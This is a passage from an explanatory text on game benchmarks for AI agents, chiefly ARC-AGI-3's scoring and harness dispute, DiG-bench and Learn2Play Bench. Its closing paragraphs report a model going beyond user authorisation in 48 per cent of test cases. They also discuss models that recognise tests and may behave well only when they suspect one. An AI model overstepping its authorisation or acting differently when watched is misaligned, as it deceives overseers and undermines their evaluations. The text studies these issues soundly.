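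Another option is to generate new variations for every evaluation. Tosch and colleagues suggest creating a family of Breakout games with slightly different ball speeds and bounces, then training on some and testing on others. Such tests do not need to be secret, but like Procgen's levels, they cannot expose habits that work throughout the family. One year's games may also be harder than the previous year's. Running the same reference players on both sets would show whether a lower score is due to the agent or the games.

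Corrections to a test can also change scores. Delfosse and colleagues promise to give substantive changes to *JAXtari*'s games or evaluation rules a new version number and a changelog entry. Their scripts also record the software version, the modification and the seed for each run. Without this information, someone comparing old and new scores could mistake the effect of a bug fix for progress.

### A checklist for a new suite

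| Design choice | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Run a random player and a player with the suspected habit | Mistaking free points for skill |
| Show that a planner, a person or another agent can pass each test | Blaming agents for impossible tests |
| Train several agents per method | Mistaking one lucky or unlucky seed for the method |
| Sample many test states | Generalising from a few unusual situations |
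| Set the number of runs from the failure rate that matters | Treating 50 clean runs as proof of safety |
| Retest the best agent on fresh runs | Reporting luck as improvement |
| Report the worst results and each test separately | Hiding rare or critical failures in an average |
| State the weights behind any overall score | Letting the games with the most edits decide the ranking |
| Hold back tests or generate new ones | Rewarding agents for training on the suite |
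| Number the versions and rerun the reference players | Mistaking a changed test for a changed agent |

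## Unfamiliar games as tests of language-model agents

A language model can serve as the policy in a game if software describes each state to it in text and sends its replies back as actions. Developers train such models on vast amounts of text and then partly by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct solutions to programming problems. This broad training makes it hard to choose states that are new to the agent. An evaluator knows that a Pong agent was trained only on Pong, but nobody can list what a commercial language model was trained on except the company that developed it. Even a state that no player could reach from the usual start may not be new, because the training text may describe it.

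The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of reasoning, found signs of such familiarity with its own puzzles. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an older set, in which the player must infer how one grid of coloured cells turns into another. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and mentioned neither the puzzles' name nor which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning nevertheless included the correct colours for 3 (green) and 6 (magenta). Keeping individual puzzles secret does not fully solve this problem, because a developer can have a model generate, solve and check millions of similar puzzles, then train on the results. The foundation therefore set up a small studio to invent new games.

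### ARC-AGI-3

The games, released in March 2026, are played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. A player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The player receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and what counts as winning. The designers relied on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

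The designers also had a practical test of whether two games were different enough. If a single program that could solve both was less than half as long as two separate programs combined, one for each game, the games were too similar.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. This is what the foundation means when it says people can solve 100 per cent of the games. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

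Luck has little effect beyond the introductory levels. The foundation's threshold was that random play should solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, although in one public game random play solves the first level once in 355. A score well above zero is therefore evidence of skill, whereas it was unclear whether this was true of the running games in *GameWorld*.

Twenty-five of the 135 games are public. The foundation uses 55 hidden games to test commercial models and another 55 for a contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them. The foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying recordings of human play, to show how little a score on those games can mean. The program works much like the Brute, which replayed its best sequence of moves in Atari.

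### Counting actions

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, including those spent finding out how the game works. For each level,

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

Here a_l is the number of actions the agent took, and h_l is the human baseline, roughly the median among the testers who completed the level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent. The foundation squares the ratio because it considers 50 per cent too generous in that case. The cap stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The foundation's text gives a maximum level score of 115 per cent, while the formula allows 132, but this doesn't affect agents that take more actions than the baseline.

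Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose that the human baselines for the first three levels are 10, 20 and 30 actions, and that an agent takes 10, 40 and 120 before getting stuck on the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.0625}{1+2+3+4+5} = \frac{1.6875}{15} \approx 11\%$$

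At the human baseline's pace, the agent would have scored 6/15, or 40 per cent, which is the maximum for three levels however fast it played. The total score is the average over all games. To limit costs, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level, so a very slow solution counts as a failure.

The baseline is less reliable for the hardest levels. If four people complete a level, the foundation uses the third-fastest result. By the same rule, if only two of the ten testers finish a game, the slower one sets the baseline for its last level. The score also excludes reasoning and any tool use that does not affect the game, so an agent can think for longer without a penalty.

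### From under 1 per cent to 100

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next two models, 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. Scores then rose to 7.78 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 and 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 two weeks later, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

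By September a model's score depended heavily on its *harness*, the software that passes observations to the model, keeps its notes and sends its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The *standard harness* carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The *provider adapter* uses the model company's features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the provider adapter. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

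The foundation published its results for the year on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 per cent, using an adapter, but that Claude Fable 5.2 led with the standard harness.

| Model | Listed or reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | not given |
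| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list omits the harness used for Claude Fable 5.2's score of 97.7 per cent. The score presumably comes from an adapter, since it is far above the model's standard score.

OpenAI's launch announcement gave only the 99.9 per cent score, and many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures come from different harnesses. Most of the improvement still came from the model. With the standard harness, changing from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra raised the score from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. Switching GPT-6 Astra to the adapter, at the same maximum reasoning effort, added about 36 points, bringing the score to 98.6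 per cent.

When the best models use adapters, their scores are so close to 100 per cent that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, though it still can with the standard harness. Secret games prevent a model from replaying known solutions, but they don't show whether a developer has trained on imitations of the games since March. The foundation calls such training domain-specific overfitting and tries to exclude it from its official scores, though outsiders can hardly detect it in a commercial model.

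### The dispute over harnesses

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8 per cent puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's researchers examined the official harness and found two likely causes. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only a record of moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. As a result, the model had to work out the game again at each move, with a shrinking record of what it had already tried.

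The researchers then kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with *compaction*, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that it trains its models to work with these settings and uses them in its own products, so a test without them gives a misleading picture.

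According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. The two companies' scores were also hard to compare because Opus 5's 30.16 per cent comes from hidden games, while GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 per cent comes from public ones, which are easier. With the same official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the hidden ones.

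The foundation's broader worry is that a harness can contain its designers' knowledge of the games. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the other public games. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0 with or without it. The foundation concluded that specially built harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games, and that a score obtained with one partly reflects its designers' knowledge.

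This objection applies more to some harnesses than to others. A hand-written strategy adds human knowledge of the game, whereas retained reasoning contains only what the model worked out earlier in the game. Between these are harnesses that add a general method. Schema and WorldModeler were built specially for playing such games. PRO-LONG keeps the full history in an outside log and retrieves only the relevant parts. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, a software developer's account of a system based on PRO-LONG, reports that the system scored similarly to Schema and WorldModeler with about 17 to 24 per cent as much billed text.

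In reinforcement-learning terms, the harness determines the observation, which limits how good a policy can be. If a Pong agent played badly when given one frame instead of the usual four, that would not show that it had never learned to return a ball. GPT-6 Astra's results with different amounts of reasoning also support this. With the standard harness, its score fell from 62.7 to 38.6 per cent when ARC Prize reduced the reasoning effort from maximum to medium. With the adapter, it scored 98.4 per cent at medium effort and, according to TNW, 96.7 per cent with the effort set to none. Thinking hard before each move may have partly made up for the memory lost with the standard harness.

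A score measures a model and its harness together. Someone deciding whether to use a product should look at the result with that product's own harness. Comparing models requires the same harness for each, though that harness may suit one model better than another. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but lost by 2 points in ARC Prize's list of best results.

Harnesses also matter for small systems. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry to the foundation's contest that ran an open model on a single graphics processor without internet access. The agent tested its guesses about a game's rules with short series of actions, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. It scored 75.56 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many design and training choices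 rather than any single component. One of the selected entries also switched after six hours to a version of the model with further reinforcement learning, so the score does not come from the harness alone.

### Text games with hidden rules

The ARC-AGI-3 harness sends each 4,096-cell frame to the model as text, so a model may fail because it cannot make out the picture, even if it is good at discovering rules. In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this difficulty with 70 games whose observations are short strings, usually one line. The player again has to discover the rules and the goal. In one game, for example, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Many games include a sandbox where the player can experiment without using up a level's limited steps.

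The researchers also translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into this format. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40 per cent on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games at launch, beat all five in about as many steps as people took. This suggests that its trouble with the original games had much to do with how they were presented. But part of the improvement could come from better memory if the translated games ran in DiG-bench's basic harness, which preserves a model's reasoning between moves where the provider allows it. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness did not. Running both versions of each game in both harnesses would separate the two explanations.

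DiG-bench's own games were harder. Opus 5, the strongest model tested in the basic harness, beat 50 of the 70 games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18. All the games are solvable, since at least one person beat each on a first attempt. But most of the players were keen puzzle-solvers, and some played for over an hour, so their success does not show that most people would beat the games.

A control experiment suggests that Gemini failed mostly because it did not know the rules. When the researchers gave it a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, without any advice on strategy, it beat 69 games instead of 18. It must therefore have been able to plan and keep track of events well enough for these games. A low score on ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, could come from failing to see the pattern, infer the goal or plan the moves.

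More elaborate harnesses did not help on DiG-bench's two hardest tiers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 did no better with one than in the basic harness. Prime Agent, a product that runs Opus 5 and had scored 95.5 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, did no better than Opus 5 in the basic harness. The basic harness already kept the model's reasoning, and most games were short enough for the model to see the whole history, so a more elaborate harness had less to improve. However, most models played each game only once and these two tiers contain 20 games, so the comparison could miss a modest benefit.

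Battleday and colleagues chose not to score the number of steps, because a good experiment often takes the player away from the goal. ARC-AGI-3 does score the number of actions, so an agent that takes 30 extra actions to confirm a rule loses points even if the rule is correct, unless the knowledge saves as many actions later. On the DiG-bench levels that both Gemini 3.1 Pro and people beat, they took about the same number of steps, 46 and 49 on average. Gemini did worse than people at discovery mainly because it often failed to finish a level.

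### Learning over repeated episodes

The previous two benchmarks test an agent's first encounter with a game, whereas *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent improves when it plays the same game several times. Its 20 text games give the agent the goal and the available actions but hide the rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not, so a model that relies on what it has read about offices will do badly until it uses the results of its actions. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the rules stay the same.

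The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The agent can improve only through what its harness carries from one episode to the next. Unlike the agent in NovGrid, it also has little time: five episodes, or ten in the five hardest games. The *learning gain* compares the end with the beginning:

$$\text{LG} = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T} y_t - \sum_{t=1}^{k} y_t\right), \qquad k = \min(3, \lfloor T/2 \rfloor)$$

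T is the number of episodes and y_t is the average normalised score in episode t. With five episodes, the formula subtracts the average of the first two from the average of the last two. An agent that scores 20, 35, 50, 60 and 60 has a gain of 32.5. An agent that works out the rules in its first episode and scores 90 every time has a gain of zero, so the gain is easy to misread without the scores.

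The table gives some of the results. All the models used OpenCode, a harness with tools for running commands and keeping files.

| Player | Peak score | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Top human player | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Top five human players | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

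Li and colleagues conclude that the top human players outperform the best agent, but this is true only of peak scores. Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher average than the top human player, and a higher peak than the top five people taken together. The researchers also picked the top players by peak score, which favours people who had a lucky game. The human records are more informative about style of play. People tried more varied strategies and repeated themselves less, while agents sometimes stopped exploring after finding a strategy that partly worked.

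Li and colleagues also ran agents that kept nothing between episodes and so could not learn from one to the next. The expected gain for such agents is about zero, and the measured gain was 0.3 points with Kimi K3 and −5.1 with Opus 5. Gains of around 20 points are much larger than these deviations from zero, but a difference of a few points between two systems may be noise.

Agents that carried experience into later episodes could keep complete records or condense them into lessons. With Kimi K3, complete records gave the best results among the methods tested outside OpenCode. A condensed lesson can be wrong, and the agent then follows it in later episodes without the evidence that would correct it. After one combination of ingredients failed in a gem-making game, one method added a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. But with Opus 5, two of the condensing methods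 had higher peaks than complete records, so the best way to keep experience seems to depend on the model.

Learning the rules was not always enough to play well. In a game about a haunted inn, one agent learned which rooms were safe for which guests but did not plan ahead, and a later guest had nowhere safe to stay. The score alone would not distinguish this planning failure from a failure to learn the rules.

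### Fast learning, goals and conduct

These benchmarks measure how quickly an agent learns to do well in an unfamiliar game. This ability is the opposite of the weakness in Atari agents that fail on easier versions of games they have mastered, but the benchmarks measure only skill. Scoring agents by the number of actions they take can even favour careless conduct. In the box gridworld, the direct route takes five steps but jams the box, while the careful detour takes seven. If the human baseline were seven steps, ARC-AGI-3's formula would give an agent that took the direct route the highest possible level score.

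The games also reveal little about an agent's goals, although working out the goal is part of the task. An agent that fails may have guessed the wrong goal and pursued it well, or guessed correctly and played badly. Reading the record of play can distinguish the two, and ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 along with the models' reasoning. But a correct guess shows only that the model worked out what the designers wanted in a game it was told to win. To learn which goal a model prefers, an evaluator could build early levels that fit two winning conditions equally well, then separate the two in a later level, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin.

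Developers test conduct separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond what the user authorised when it faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its product safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. How reassuring that second result is depends on the number of cases. GPT-6 Astra is also far better at ARC-AGI-3, but two models from one company are too few to establish whether skill and restraint improve together.

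Tests of conduct have another weakness when the agent is a language model, which may recognise that it is being tested. Its training text includes descriptions of benchmarks, and developers have reported models writing in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. This is a bigger problem for measuring conduct than for scoring a new game, because recognising a test does not by itself solve an unfamiliar puzzle, but a model might behave well only when it suspects a test. The evaluator would then learn little about its behaviour in ordinary use. Artificial states make this worse. While an Atari network cannot reason about why the opponent's paddle has frozen, a language model that finds an unguarded password beside an impossible task may infer that somebody put it there on purpose.
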